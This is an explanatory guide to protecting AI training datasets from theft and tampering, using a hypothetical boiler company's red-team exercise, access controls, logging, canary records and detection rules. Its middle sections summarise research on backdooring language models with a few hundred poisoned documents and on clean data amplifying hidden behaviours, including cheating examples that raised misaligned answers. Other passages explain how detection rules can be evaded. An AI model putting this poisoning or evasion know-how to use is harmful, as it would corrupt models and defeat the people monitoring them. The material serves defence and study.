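A marker file's contents can end up in a model's training data, because many training jobs read every file in a folder. The marker also has to differ from a canary record, because when testers open it, it must trigger only the alarms that a real file would.

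Listing files is the least intrusive method but also the easiest to overrate. Cloud storage services usually treat permission to list files and permission to read them separately, so a team that can list a million files may not be able to open any of them. The file names can also be sensitive if customers have labelled their photographs with their own names.

Testers can offer the hash, or fingerprint, of a large file as evidence that they had access to it, because nobody can turn the hash back into the file. However, some storage services display a hash beside each file name, so a tester could report it without having read the file. The control team can prevent this by choosing a random number during the exercise and having the testers' program put it in front of the file's contents before computing the hash. The program should run where the file is already stored, since computing the hash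 on a tester's laptop means copying the file there first. Hashes are unsafe for very short records, because anyone can compute the hashes of, for example, all 10,000 possible four-digit gate codes and see which one matches.

A synthetic copy is the only one of the five that tests a large theft from start to finish. The synthetic records should not come from a model trained on the real ones, because the model might reproduce some of the real records.

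Marlpit combines three methods. Before the exercise, the manager opens a support ticket about their own boiler and includes a nonsense phrase. The ticket goes through the normal export, so it gets the same permissions as every other ticket from that night. Opening that night's file would show all of its roughly 1,200 tickets, so the testers search the file where it is stored and display only the line with the phrase, while the manager watches. They also list the files in the bucket and copy 1.8 million invented tickets from a second bucket with the same settings.

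Access to the planted ticket is weak evidence of access to the older files, whose permissions may differ. The manager could plant tickets months before the exercise, or have a data engineer compare the ticket's permissions with those on a sample of old files afterward.

### Permission to change the data is a separate finding

Read access and write access lead to different harms and need different remedies, so a report is not much use unless it specifies whether the team could read the data, change it, or both. TIBER-EU also separates the two, requiring at least three scenarios per test, including one about confidentiality and another about data integrity.

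Testers can usually check for write access by reading the permission settings. Another control might still block a write, so the only way to be sure is to try one, for example by creating an empty file in a folder that no program reads and then deleting it. NIST uses creating and modifying files as its example of what a plan should explicitly prohibit, so a plan that allows such a test has to say so explicitly.

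Even this would be risky in the labelling contractor's folder, since Marlpit's import script reads every file there. NVIDIA suggests asking in tabletop exercises whether the people responsible for a model would know if somebody had made changes. At Marlpit they would not have known, since no alarm went off when the red team used the contractor's access.

### How few changes can matter

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the rest of a large dataset dilutes a few hundred altered records enough to make them harmless. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data. These documents were intended to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. In this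 study, the behaviour was producing gibberish.

The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for the largest models, which trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. In fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples an attacker needed also changed little when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

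After Marlpit's fix, a stolen contractor login still exposes a batch of 500 answers, twice the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used to make models produce gibberish. But 250 might not be enough at Marlpit, because gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach and they did not test whether a backdoor from early training survives the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. When they continued training on clean data alone, another backdoor slowly weakened.

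Adding clean data can also bring out a behaviour that a model doesn't learn from the altered data alone. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the copy responded in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

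The explanation they propose is that the model has to work out what the odd behaviour belongs to. In the poisoned lists, the task (continuing a series of numbers) and the name always occur together. The clean lists show the task without the behaviour, which leaves the name as the likelier cause. They describe this with a simple regression model:

```
L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))
```

L is the share of the behaviour that appears when the trigger is present. There are n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the influence of the original model, which doesn't show the behaviour. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 1/31.3, or about 3%. Adding 100,000 clean examples raises L to about 76% if they closely match the poisoned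 ones (q = 1), but leaves it at 3% if they are unrelated (q = 0).

The effect extends beyond German. Clarke and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating on tasks, each with an instruction that encouraged the cheating. When the model later received that instruction, 6.7% of its answers to unrelated questions were harmful or otherwise misaligned. The rate rose to 15.7% when they fine-tuned on a set of the same size in which only 20% of the examples showed cheating and the rest were clean.

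The researchers tested only fine-tuning, with small models and artificial datasets, but the result still matters for anyone who checks data in pieces. If Marlpit trained a test model on one suspicious batch and found nothing wrong, the same batch could still do harm among the 19,500 other answers, which are all of the same kind.

### Testing changes on a replica

Hawkins recommends testing model poisoning outside production. A red team should likewise test the effects of altered data without changing the data a company trains on. This means building a replica pipeline, with copies of the cleaning script, the import script, the training job and the tests a model must pass before release. The replica should use invented or already approved data, and nothing it produces should be able to reach customers.

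The change can be harmless. Marlpit's team adds answers about an imaginary boiler, the Marlpit Zero, that all end with the word "pomegranate". If the finished replica also outputs "pomegranate" when asked about that boiler, the added answers got through every check. If it doesn't, the team looks at each stage to see whether a script removed the answers or the model failed to learn them. Only removal by a script is evidence that a control worked. Because of Clarke and colleagues' result, the team mixes its answers into a full-sized set of ordinary ones.

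### A proposal for exercises at frontier companies

In *AI Integrity* (June 2026), Banerjee and Aarne propose that the US government run regular red team exercises at the companies that build the most advanced models. Their precedent is Eligible Receiver, a classified 1997 exercise in which an NSA team used publicly available tools to show how poorly military networks and critical infrastructure were defended. The findings helped bring about what later became US Cyber Command.

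Two kinds of team would divide the work, because few people are expert in both network intrusion and machine learning. Teams from the intelligence agencies would try to gain access to training-data repositories, computing clusters and development pipelines. Specialist security firms would start from an assumed level of access and try to damage a model or give it hidden behaviour. These firms would have full access and knowledge of the defences in the first rounds and less in later rounds, to find the minimum defence that stops them.

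One or two companies would volunteer for a pilot, and two or three more would join in the second year. By the third year, exercises could become compulsory for frontier developers that hold large federal contracts or count as critical infrastructure.

Banerjee and Aarne want training-data repositories among the targets mainly because an intruder could tamper with the data, but this kind of exercise would also reveal weaknesses that allow theft. They doubt that screening would catch the tampering. If a filter caught 99.9% of poisoned documents, an attacker would need 1,000 times as many. Starting from the 250 documents that were enough in Souly and colleagues' study, they calculate that the larger number would still be only 0.00029% of a 100-trillion-token training corpus. This assumes that 250 documents would also be enough for a model almost 400 times larger than any in the study, which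 nobody has shown.

They say they are unsure how to test the poisoning of a frontier model's pretraining data. A test that ended early could exaggerate the danger, because later training might remove the hidden behaviour. A test on a real training run could leave the model poisoned and force the company to start again, at enormous cost. They recommend replica pipelines for the machine learning attacks, but aren't confident that a replica is realistic enough. Their doubt seems justified for pretraining, since a full-sized replica would cost about as much as the original. A fine-tuning pipeline like Marlpit's is much cheaper to copy.

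The results would be classified to avoid giving attackers a guide, and the participating companies would share anonymised lessons. Marlpit would therefore learn little from these exercises and has to rely on its own.

### A sample finding

Marlpit's finding fits on one page. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) lists what a report should contain, including the flags the team did and did not reach, any leg-ups, and the attack path.

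| Item | Finding |
|---|---|
| Objective | Read the planted ticket in the nightly export: reached |
| Start | An engineer's login and work files; no leg-ups |
| Path | Engineer's account → notebook server → the server's service account → export bucket |
| Control that held | The bucket refused the engineer's own account |
| Control that failed | The bucket accepted the notebook server's service account, which any engineer can use from a notebook |
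| Records reachable | About 1.8 million raw tickets, assuming that older files have the same permissions |
| Records displayed | One, the security manager's own |
| Real records copied | None |
| Write access | None, according to the settings; not tried |
| Time taken | 5 hours 20 minutes to reach the ticket; 48 minutes to copy 3.6 gigabytes of invented tickets |
| Alerts raised | One, for a login from a new device, which the employee on duty closed as a false alarm; none for the search or the copying |
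| Cheapest fix | Remove the notebook server's permission to read the export bucket, about an hour's work |

The team saw only files and their sizes, and a data engineer converted these into the number of reachable tickets after the exercise. Directors tend to read "1.8 million records reachable" as "1.8 million records stolen", so the report gives the number displayed and the number copied right below the number reachable.

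The easiest fix would close this path but leave its cause in place, and NIST would have the testers look for the cause too. Three years ago, somebody gave the notebook server access to the raw export for a month-long project, and Marlpit has no process for revoking such permissions.

The team should not wait for the final report to disclose a serious finding. It tells the manager on the first day, and the manager removes the permission that evening. Majumdar and colleagues want companies to check that each fix works and causes no new problem, and NIST says that only an exact repeat of the original test can confirm that a fix works. A week later the team follows the same path again, and the notebook server can no longer access the bucket. But the team also finds a file of 60,000 raw tickets in an old folder on the server, where an engineer saved it during the month-long project.

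## Limiting who and what can reach the data

Marlpit's fix had not covered the file of 60,000 raw tickets on the notebook server, because nobody knew the file was there. A company can only protect data it knows it has, so it needs to inventory its data before adding controls to block intruders.

### Listing the datasets and their copies

The advice for Azure ML that Hawkins and Thompson summarise begins with an inventory of models, pipelines, datasets and anything they depend on from other companies. Marlpit already has its table of 12 kinds of copy, and the manager adds an owner and a deletion date to each row. A list kept by hand soon goes out of date, so every job that writes a copy now records it, and a weekly scan looks for large files with no record. The scan would have found the 60,000 tickets on the server, but it can't find a copy on somebody's own laptop.

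NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK, recommends keeping a signed record of where data came from and the path it took through an AI system. The record is mainly for tracing tampering, but it also shows which copies exist. The agencies also want owners to classify data by sensitivity and generally give an AI system's output the same classification as its input. The rule for outputs makes sense for embeddings and half-trained models, but applied literally, it would make the support assistant's answers as confidential as the tickets, so no customer could read them.

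The inventory does not prevent access to the data, and an intruder who read it would have much less searching to do. Marlpit therefore lets only the manager and the two data engineers read the whole list.

### Making a stolen login less useful

Hawkins recommends giving people who work on training systems a second account that they use only for that work. Engineers read email under their everyday account, so a phishing email that captures that login doesn't give access to the data. The separation is weak if an engineer uses both accounts on one computer, because an intruder who controls the computer can wait for the second login. Using the second account on a separate laptop without email is safer.

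Short-lived credentials help most when somebody finds an old one. The AWS keys that Truffle Security rechecked in August would have been useless long before then if they had lasted only an hour. Short lifetimes help much less against an intruder who is already inside. Marlpit's red team copied 3.6 gigabytes in 48 minutes, which is less than an hour-long credential would have allowed. A training run that lasts for days also has to renew its credential automatically, and an intruder on the training machine can do the same.

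Hawkins also suggests restricting notebooks and model storage to known internet addresses. A thief who finds a key in a public repository then can't use it from any other address, though an intruder on Marlpit's own network still can. Another suggestion is to switch machines off on a schedule. If the notebook server runs only from 7 a.m. to 8 p.m. on weekdays, an intruder can use it for 65 hours a week instead of 168.

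### Opening untrusted datasets in isolation

An intruder may not need a login if an engineer opens a dataset that contains a hidden program. The safest place to open a dataset is a temporary machine with no credentials, company data or network connection. The engineer converts the dataset to plain text there, copies out only the result and deletes the machine. A hidden program can still run, but there is nothing to steal and no way to send anything out. At Hugging Face in July, the intruder reached credentials through the machine that processed the malicious dataset.

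Conversion removes programs but not false or poisoned content, and the software that isolates the machine can have flaws. Hawkins advises running notebooks without administrator rights and in a "virtual environment". In Python, the language of most notebooks, this term usually means a separate set of software libraries. Unlike a separate virtual machine, that doesn't restrict the files a program can read.

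### One identity for each job

An intruder who takes over a job can read whatever the job's service account can read. In a draft outline of security controls for AI, NIST (2026) suggests giving training pipelines, live models and monitoring programs separate identities. Each service account should have access only to specific datasets, models and computing resources. Hawkins and Thompson similarly advise limiting a service account to one pipeline in Vertex AI.

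At Marlpit, one account runs both the training of the ticket sorter and the fine-tuning of the assistant. Malicious code in either job can therefore read both the 1.5 million tickets and the 20,000 answers. If each job had its own account, the code could read only one of these datasets.

This works only if Marlpit also controls who may choose the account for a job. Otherwise an intruder can start a new job under the more powerful account, much as Unit 42 did on Vertex AI. With more accounts, there are also more permissions to forget, as happened with the notebook server's access to the raw export, so Marlpit now gives every such permission an end date.

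A company can also separate the stages of the pipeline. If Marlpit keeps raw tickets, cleaned tickets and the live assistant in different cloud projects, an intruder in one project has no permissions in the next. The cleaning script still has to cross a boundary to read raw tickets and write cleaned ones, which makes it an obvious target. The backup job and the administrators of the whole cloud account can cross the boundaries too.

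For Vertex AI, Hawkins and Thompson also recommend a boundary around the cloud services themselves, which can stop somebody with a valid login and read access from copying data to an outside account. But it can't block a route the company has approved, such as the folder Marlpit shares with its labelling contractor.

### Encryption and valid logins

Marlpit's cloud provider had encrypted the export bucket, but this didn't slow the red team down. With "encryption at rest", the storage service encrypts files when it writes them to disk and decrypts them for any program with permission to read them. An intruder with an authorised account can therefore read the same text as the account's owner. Encryption at rest protects against someone who bypasses the service, for example by stealing a disk.

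A stronger arrangement keeps the encryption keys in a separate service with its own permissions and administrators, so that a reader needs permission for both the file and the key. If somebody makes the bucket public by mistake, strangers still can't read the files, and neither can a storage administrator. But the training job needs both permissions, so anyone who controls the job has both.

Confidential computing also keeps data encrypted in a machine's memory, where only the processor can decrypt it. The key service releases the key only if the machine's hardware certificate, like the one used in private inference, identifies an approved program. NSA and its partners recommend processing sensitive data in memory protected this way.

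| Who tries to read the data | Encryption at rest | Separately held key | Confidential computing with an approved program |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief with a stolen disk | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| An administrator of the storage | Can read it | Blocked, unless also allowed to use the key | Blocked |
| An operator of the training machine | Can read it | Can read it | Blocked |
| Someone who changes the training code | Can read it | Can read it | Blocked until somebody approves the change |
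| Someone with the login of an engineer who may read the data | Can read it | Can read it | Can read whatever the program displays |

Confidential computing suits a training job that runs the same program every night, but it is poorly suited to exploratory work, where engineers use notebooks to run code that nobody has approved in advance. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) shows that in February the company considered studying whether it could use confidential computing throughout its model research. Neither of the two projects it had started by April was this study.

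### Leaving less to steal

If an intruder gets past all of this, the damage depends on what the files contain. Sorting a ticket requires a description of the boiler's fault but not its location, so Marlpit can leave addresses and photographs out of the export. Scanning for secrets before training also helps, but it works better for cloud keys, which have a recognisable format, than for four-digit gate codes, which could be years or model numbers.

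NSA and its partners suggest replacing sensitive details with realistic false ones. This has an advantage over Marlpit's placeholders when the script misses something. Suppose it catches 80% of gate codes. Placeholders would leave only real codes visible, whereas with invented codes only one visible code in five would be real, and a thief couldn't easily tell which.

Removing names often fails to make data anonymous because other details can identify a person in combination. Marlpit's cleaned tickets still give the boiler model, the town and the month of installation. With 40 models, 50 towns and 120 months, there are 240,000 combinations for 100,000 customers. If customers were spread evenly, the chance that nobody else shared a particular customer's combination would be:

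```
(1 − 1/240,000)^99,999 ≈ 0.66
```

About two-thirds of customers would then be unique. The real share would be lower, because many people buy the same few models and live in the same large towns. But a neighbour might know all three details, or the customer might have mentioned them in an online review. Anyone who matches these details to a ticket can read the rest of it, including any holiday dates. If the script always gives the same customer the same placeholder, so that engineers can follow a recurring fault, one match also identifies that customer's other tickets.

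Less precise details make customers much harder to identify. With the year of installation instead of the month, there are only 20,000 combinations, and fewer than 1% of customers would be unique. Free text could still identify someone, since a customer may write that theirs is the only house on the lane, so Marlpit must keep protecting the cleaned tickets as personal data.

### Deletion dates

Hawkins recommends regularly deleting old model files that nobody needs, and the same applies to datasets. Marlpit exports about 1,200 tickets a night, so the 1.8 million in the bucket go back about four years. The cleaning script normally needs only the latest file. If Marlpit deletes each file after 30 days, the bucket will hold about 36,000 tickets, or 2% of the current number.

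This is less convenient for the manager, because Marlpit can no longer rebuild the training corpus in a night and would have to export the old tickets from the helpdesk system again. The deletion date also has to apply to backups. If Marlpit keeps backups for 90 days, the old exports will still exist for three months after they disappear from the bucket.

NSA and its partners, however, prefer a store where people can add data but not change existing entries, because this makes tampering easier to detect. Each lasting edit becomes a new entry, so the store keeps every old version, though the agencies accept that owners may need to delete some material. A company could keep the fingerprint of a large deleted file to check whether a surviving copy is genuine.

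Monitoring for misuse also requires keeping data. Anthropic says that promising zero data retention to all its customers would "greatly hamper" its efforts to detect misuse.

### Government guidance on AI data

The joint guidance from NSA and its partners makes ten recommendations. Several concern access, such as classifying, encrypting and masking data. Others mainly concern integrity, such as digitally signing datasets and every later revision. The agencies also recommend securely erasing drives before reusing them, which is narrower than setting a deletion date for each dataset.

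The guidance covers theft less thoroughly than tampering. After its ten general recommendations, it discusses three risks in detail: unreliable sources, maliciously altered data, and data that gradually stops resembling what the model sees in use. Theft is not one of the three, so the advice on preventing it comes mostly from the general recommendations.

The agencies also recommend adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples, but later experiments by Souly and colleagues and by Clarke and colleagues suggest that this may not help and can even backfire. This is another reason to control who can write to a dataset.

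NIST is working on more specific rules, called overlays. An overlay selects security controls from NIST's existing catalogue for ordinary computer systems and adapts them to a particular kind of system. The January 2026 outline covers predictive AI, which would include Marlpit's ticket sorter. A separate volume would cover generative AI such as the assistant. Besides separate identities, the proposed controls include isolating processes, partitioning systems and minimising personal information in training and testing.

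The outline is weak on theft. NIST applies its control against exfiltration to deployed models and their maintenance, but not to training. It assumes that the impact may be lower during development and that ordinary IT controls may prevent theft there. Development systems may well have those controls, but IBM's and Marlpit's red teams both got into such systems with valid credentials.

NIST planned to publish the first two drafts for public comment by the end of June 2026 and to finish the series in 2027. As of 20 October, the January outline was still the latest document on NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* page. NIST renamed the project because an executive order of 29 September requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The project still covers training and test data.

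The overlays also rely on NIST's 2025 list of attacks on AI systems. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition that focuses on AI agents, with comments due by 18 December. A company that needs controls now will have to choose them from the existing catalogue.

### What Anthropic has promised to protect

Developers of the most advanced models publish security commitments, but a commitment to protect a model doesn't necessarily cover the data used to train it, as Anthropic's documents show.

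Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety commitments, in 2023. Non-binding plans that it added in October 2024 partly covered data. They included data classification and separate permissions for each role, and they listed training techniques among the assets to protect. The strictest rules were for model weights. Employees would need a stated reason, a colleague's approval and a hardware device to get temporary access to them.

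Anthropic described the security side of the stronger safeguards it put into effect in 2025 as "protecting model weights". One measure limits how fast data can leave its network. This makes weights harder to steal because the files are so large, but it protects a small dataset much less. If such a limit made a terabyte take 30 days to leave, a 100-megabyte fine-tuning set would still get out in about four minutes, and Marlpit's 3-gigabyte corpus in just over two hours.

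Anthropic's current goals, updated on 19 October (Anthropic, 2026), include a major hardening of internal systems against attempts to compromise "our model weights, model training, etc." The goals do not name datasets, though "etc." might cover them, and the public version leaves out some details for security reasons. Better protection for systems that hold both weights and datasets would also help protect the datasets.

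The emphasis on weights is understandable, because Anthropic is mainly worried about catastrophic misuse, and a thief with the weights can run the model immediately. Anthropic's legislative proposals (2026) similarly list the theft or malicious alteration of a model's weights as the first kind of "critical safety incident". Customers whose records are in a dataset have a different concern, and they would need a promise from Anthropic or any other developer that covers the dataset by name.

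### When controls slow down research

Strict access rules slow researchers down, especially in exploratory work such as investigating Marlpit's noise complaints. If each request for data takes three days to approve, an engineer will either give up or ask for all the data at once and keep it.

Keeping a private copy is the worse outcome for security. Suppose Marlpit removes four engineers' access to the corpus, and three of them respond by saving copies on their laptops. The permission list looks better, but three copies are now outside the inventory and won't be deleted on schedule. Strict rules give people another reason to make private copies, but they aren't the only cause. The 60,000 tickets on the notebook server were left over from a time when access was easy.

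In May 2026, Anthropic was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments to test how much productivity its staff would lose under isolation, though it has not published a figure. It plans to isolate some of the systems that run its finished models in the near future. This is probably easier than isolating research, because running a finished model requires far less exploratory access to data.

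The best way to stop engineers from making private copies of the data is to make safe access quicker than copying. In 2024, Anthropic planned user-friendly tools that would let researchers work without direct access to the model weights. A company can do something similar with data by giving engineers a small, safe sample for everyday work and granting access to the full dataset within minutes when they need it.

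### Three controls at Marlpit

Marlpit's manager adopts three controls. The first gives each of the four machine learning engineers and two data engineers a second account, called a data account, that works only on a separate laptop without email. The MLOps platform, the old notebook server and the training code repository now accept only data accounts. Without the restriction on the repository, an intruder with an everyday account could still have the nightly job copy the corpus.

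The second control is to use a sample for everyday work. A new notebook server can read only 15,000 cleaned tickets, a random 1% of the corpus. Two members of the support staff read them all and remove any addresses and gate codes that the script missed. At 20 seconds a ticket, this takes about 83 hours, while checking the whole corpus would take more than 8,000.

The third is a 30-day deletion date for raw exports and for files in notebook folders.

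| Whose login is lost | Before, with one account | After, everyday account | After, data account |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine learning engineer's | 60,000 raw tickets; 1.5 million cleaned tickets; 20,000 fine-tuning examples | 15,000 checked tickets | 1.5 million cleaned tickets; 20,000 fine-tuning examples |
| A data engineer's | 1.8 million raw tickets; 1.5 million cleaned tickets | 15,000 checked tickets | 36,000 raw tickets; 1.5 million cleaned tickets |

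A phishing email is now most likely to expose the checked sample. A stolen data account would still expose the whole corpus, but that account is harder to steal because nobody uses it to read email or browse the web.

In the sample's second week, an engineer wants to study the fault that can let exhaust gas into a room. The fault appears in only 40 of the 1.5 million tickets. A 1% sample would contain 0.4 of them on average, and this one contains none. The engineer could save the 40 tickets from the data laptop to a memory stick, but the manager instead has the support staff check them the same afternoon and adds all 40 to the sample.

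## Detecting theft and responding to it

Someone who steals one of Marlpit's data accounts can still read all 1.5 million cleaned tickets, and the reads will look like ordinary work. The job that trains the ticket sorter reads the whole corpus every night, and the backup job reads it every week, both through authorised accounts. It is routine for a login to open every record within five minutes in a training pipeline, though it would be alarming in a payroll system.

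An intruder's access to a dataset may involve the same account and files as legitimate research, but the hour, the machine and the order of the actions can differ. In the CISA exercise, defenders noticed a stolen key because the red team used it at unusual hours. CloudSEK's *AI infrastructure as a strategic target in modern cyber conflict*, an article by a security company, is therefore a little too pessimistic in saying that the intruder leaves the same footprint as legitimate research. To notice such differences, a company needs a record of who read which file.

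### Logs that are off by default

AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure automatically record changes to a customer's resources, such as the creation of a bucket. They don't record file reads by default, partly because reads are much more frequent.

According to AWS's *Logging data events*, reads of individual files in S3, Amazon's storage service, aren't logged unless the customer turns on this logging and pays extra. The same is true of activity on vector indexes, on the retrieval stores in Bedrock (Amazon's service for building AI applications) and in SageMaker's version of MLflow. AWS's *WKLD.07* advises customers to turn on this logging for any bucket with sensitive or business-critical data. Customers can choose to log only writes, but then copying a dataset leaves no entry.

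Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs* describes a similar default, except for some parts of BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. Customers can also exempt chosen accounts from logging. If they exempt the training job's account, perhaps because it produces so many entries, an intruder who took over the job could read the corpus without leaving a trace in this log.

Azure's "resource logs" cover reads of stored files, but according to Microsoft's *Diagnostic settings in Azure Monitor*, Azure doesn't collect them by default. Microsoft's *Monitor Azure Blob Storage* explains that Azure generates the entries anyway but doesn't store them until the customer chooses where to send them. A company that turns the logs on after a theft therefore can't recover the entries that cover it.

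The size of an access log depends on how a company packs its data into files. If Marlpit stored every ticket as a separate file, the nightly training run would add 1.5 million entries to the log, or about 550 million a year. With 5,000 tickets to a file, it adds 300 a night. But each entry then shows only that somebody opened a file, so Marlpit would have to assume that they read all 5,000 tickets in it.

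The storage log can also misidentify who read a dataset. If an engineer opens it through the MLOps platform, the storage log shows only the platform's service account, so finding the engineer requires the platform's log as well. Azure ML has such a log for datasets, and Microsoft's *Queries for the AmlDataSetEvent table* includes a query that counts reads by user and dataset. Neither log records reads of a copy on an engineer's laptop.

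### Alerts that ignore successful reads

In November 2025, AWS extended its automatic alerts for unusual activity to operations on individual files (AWS, 2025). These alerts mostly won't catch the theft of a dataset, because AWS explains that the alert for an unusual number of requests counts only writes, not reads. A second alert, for an unusual number of errors, counts both, so it could catch an intruder who keeps trying buckets that refuse access.

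That second alert works only where permissions are tight. SentinelOne's *Understanding Threat Vectors in Using Amazon SageMaker AI* describes a default notebook role that could list, read and write every bucket in the customer's AWS account. An intruder in such a notebook would not be denied access to any of those buckets.

Customers can build their own alert for reads. AWS offers summaries of each five-minute period that show who used a resource and how often, and these are much smaller than the full log.

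### IBM's detection rules

When Hawkins and Thompson published their study in January 2025, there were few public rules for detecting misuse of MLOps platforms. Hawkins has since published some for Azure ML and SageMaker. These rules detect a sequence of actions by one identity, because each action is harmless by itself.

The SageMaker rule for theft matches when the same identity, from the same network address, lists the models, looks up the details of one, checks whether a bucket keeps old versions of its files, and reads a file, all within 24 hours. If the identity also writes a file, a second rule reports possible tampering. The Azure ML rule for tampering combines the storage log with the platform's logs, and its results show the account, the replaced files and the model they belong to.

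The theft rule would never match on a default AWS setup, because one of its four conditions is that a file was read, and AWS doesn't log file reads by default. A company could install the rule, see no alerts for a year and wrongly conclude that nobody had stolen anything.

The rule would also miss an intruder who changes accounts partway through or waits a day between steps. IBM's team used four identities in one of its attack chains. A longer time window would catch slower intruders, but it would also flag more engineers doing legitimate work.

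In a 2025 presentation, Hawkins lists rules for detecting when someone lists, steals or poisons datasets in Azure ML, but the SageMaker rules cover only models and notebook settings. For MLflow, the operator has to turn on detailed logging when starting the server. One suggested MLflow search looks for the name of IBM's own attack tool, so it will miss anyone who uses different software or changes the name.

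### Likely false alarms

Engineers also list models, read one and replace it when they release a new version. If each of Marlpit's four machine learning engineers did this twice a week, the tampering rule would raise about 400 alarms a year, and probably none would indicate a theft. People soon stop investigating alarms that are almost always false. During the red team exercise, the employee on duty had already dismissed a genuine one.

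Measuring the volume of reads doesn't work much better at Marlpit. KQL Search's *HUNT 03 Storage Blob Exfiltration*, a query for Azure logs, picks out any network address that reads more than 500 files or one gigabyte in an hour. Marlpit's nightly training job reads 3 gigabytes, so it would exceed the one-gigabyte limit every time. A thief who took the fine-tuning set, 100 megabytes in a few files, would stay below both limits.

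Other rules flag activity that hasn't been seen recently or before. Elastic's *AWS SageMaker Execution Role Passed by Unusual Principal* flags an account that uses a particular SageMaker role for the first time in seven days. Its *Azure Storage Blob Retrieval via AzCopy* flags the first time someone uses a common copying tool with a temporary access token to retrieve files from a storage account. Both can catch small thefts because they don't depend on how much data is taken. But the first rule also flags an engineer who uses the role after a week's holiday, and it misses an intruder using an account that used the role the day before. Elastic notes that the copying tool also has legitimate uses, such as moving data to another system.

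Marlpit gets more use out of the controls it already has. Its data accounts should be used only on six known laptops, so a login from any other machine justifies a phone call. The fine-tuning set is also easier to monitor than the corpus because hardly anyone reads it between training runs. The manager sets an alert for every read outside a scheduled run and expects about ten a month, few enough to ask about each one.

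These alerts won't catch an intruder who controls the training job, since the job is supposed to read the data. Marlpit might still notice the data leaving.

### How long a transfer limit delays a thief

A limit on outgoing traffic, such as Anthropic's, gives a company time to notice a large theft. The time a thief needs is:

```
seconds = 8 × size in bytes / speed in bits per second
```

The 8 is there because a byte has eight bits. With a limit of 100 megabits per second:

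| What the thief copies | Size | Time to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning set | 100 megabytes | 8 seconds |
| Marlpit's training corpus | 3 gigabytes | 4 minutes |
| Weights of a large model | 1 terabyte | About 22 hours |
| Large training corpus | 50 terabytes | About 46 days |

Limits on outgoing traffic therefore protect large assets but not small curated ones. Marlpit would have to limit its whole connection to about 9 kilobits per second, slower than a 1990s dial-up modem, to make copying out the fine-tuning set take at least a day.

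The figures for large assets are also optimistic. Text often compresses to about a quarter of its size, which would reduce the 46 days to about 12. Weights compress much less. A theft of weights that starts at 6 p.m. on a Friday is over by Saturday afternoon, so the delay helps only if somebody is watching at the weekend. A thief with a working cloud key can also download files from the cloud provider without using the company's connection.

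### Canary records

A canary record can reveal a theft that doesn't appear in the logs. Marlpit might add an invented customer to a dataset, with an email address that the manager controls and has used nowhere else. If a message arrives at that address, somebody has probably taken the data.

Suppose a thief copies a random share f of the records, and the dataset contains c canaries. Each canary has a probability of 1 − f of being left behind, so the probability that the thief takes at least one is:

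```
1 − (1 − f)^c
```

With f = 0.1 and c = 20, this is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. If the thief copies only 1% of the records, Marlpit would need about 300 canaries for a 95% chance.

Thieves rarely choose records at random. A thief who copies whole files will take a canary every time if each file contains one, but a thief who searches for passwords will take only canaries that look like passwords. Placing canaries where a thief would look is therefore better than adding more of them.

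A stolen canary reveals the theft only if the thief uses it or somebody finds it, for example in a dataset offered for sale. If u is the probability that a thief uses a given stolen canary, and the uses are independent, then the probability of detection is 1 − (1 − f × u)^c. With u = 0.1, the probability of detection falls from 88% to 18%. A blackmailer who writes to every customer will use all the stolen canaries, but a rival who wants Marlpit's answers for training has no reason to write to anyone.

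If each copy of the data has different canaries, they also help to show which copy leaked, much as Dragos could match each stolen secret to a single prompt. Marlpit can use different canaries for its labelling contractor, its backups and its export bucket.

Canaries must be kept out of training. Otherwise the assistant might give a customer an invented email address, and the customer's message to that address would look like evidence of a theft. At Marlpit, the nightly export job adds one invented customer to each file, and the cleaning script removes the record before the other tickets enter the training corpus. The script needs a list of the invented customers, and an intruder who finds the list can remove them too. Someone who controls a training job gets data without canaries, because the script has already removed them.

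A decoy file avoids part of the problem. Marlpit puts a file with an attractive name in the corpus bucket but leaves it off the training job's list of files to read. Only the weekly backup job is expected to read it, so if the company logs reads, any other read raises an alarm immediately, even if whoever opened the file never uses its contents.

### Revoking access and finding out what was read

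An email demanding money arrives at the email address of one of the invented customers and quotes the dates of an invented holiday. That address appears in only one night's export file, so the manager knows which file leaked.

The read log shows that a data engineer's account opened 12 of the 30 export files on Sunday, when the engineer was at a wedding. The previous Thursday, the engineer opened a public dataset on the data laptop instead of the isolated machine, and a hidden program took control of the laptop. The alert for unknown machines did not trigger because the reads came from the data laptop, a known machine. The 12 files total about 29 megabytes, which would take just over two seconds to transfer at 100 megabits per second.

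The manager suspends the account and ends its open sessions, since changing the password doesn't always end them. The engineers replace every credential stored on the laptop and look for accounts or keys the intruder may have created. They disconnect the laptop but don't wipe it, because it may hold the only evidence of what the program did.

The manager also pauses the 30-day deletion of exports so that none of the stolen files are deleted before someone has listed the customers in them. Logs need to be kept longer than the data, because a thief may wait months before using what was stolen. They also need protection from an intruder with administrator rights. Microsoft, for example, lets customers send Azure logs to storage that prevents later changes.

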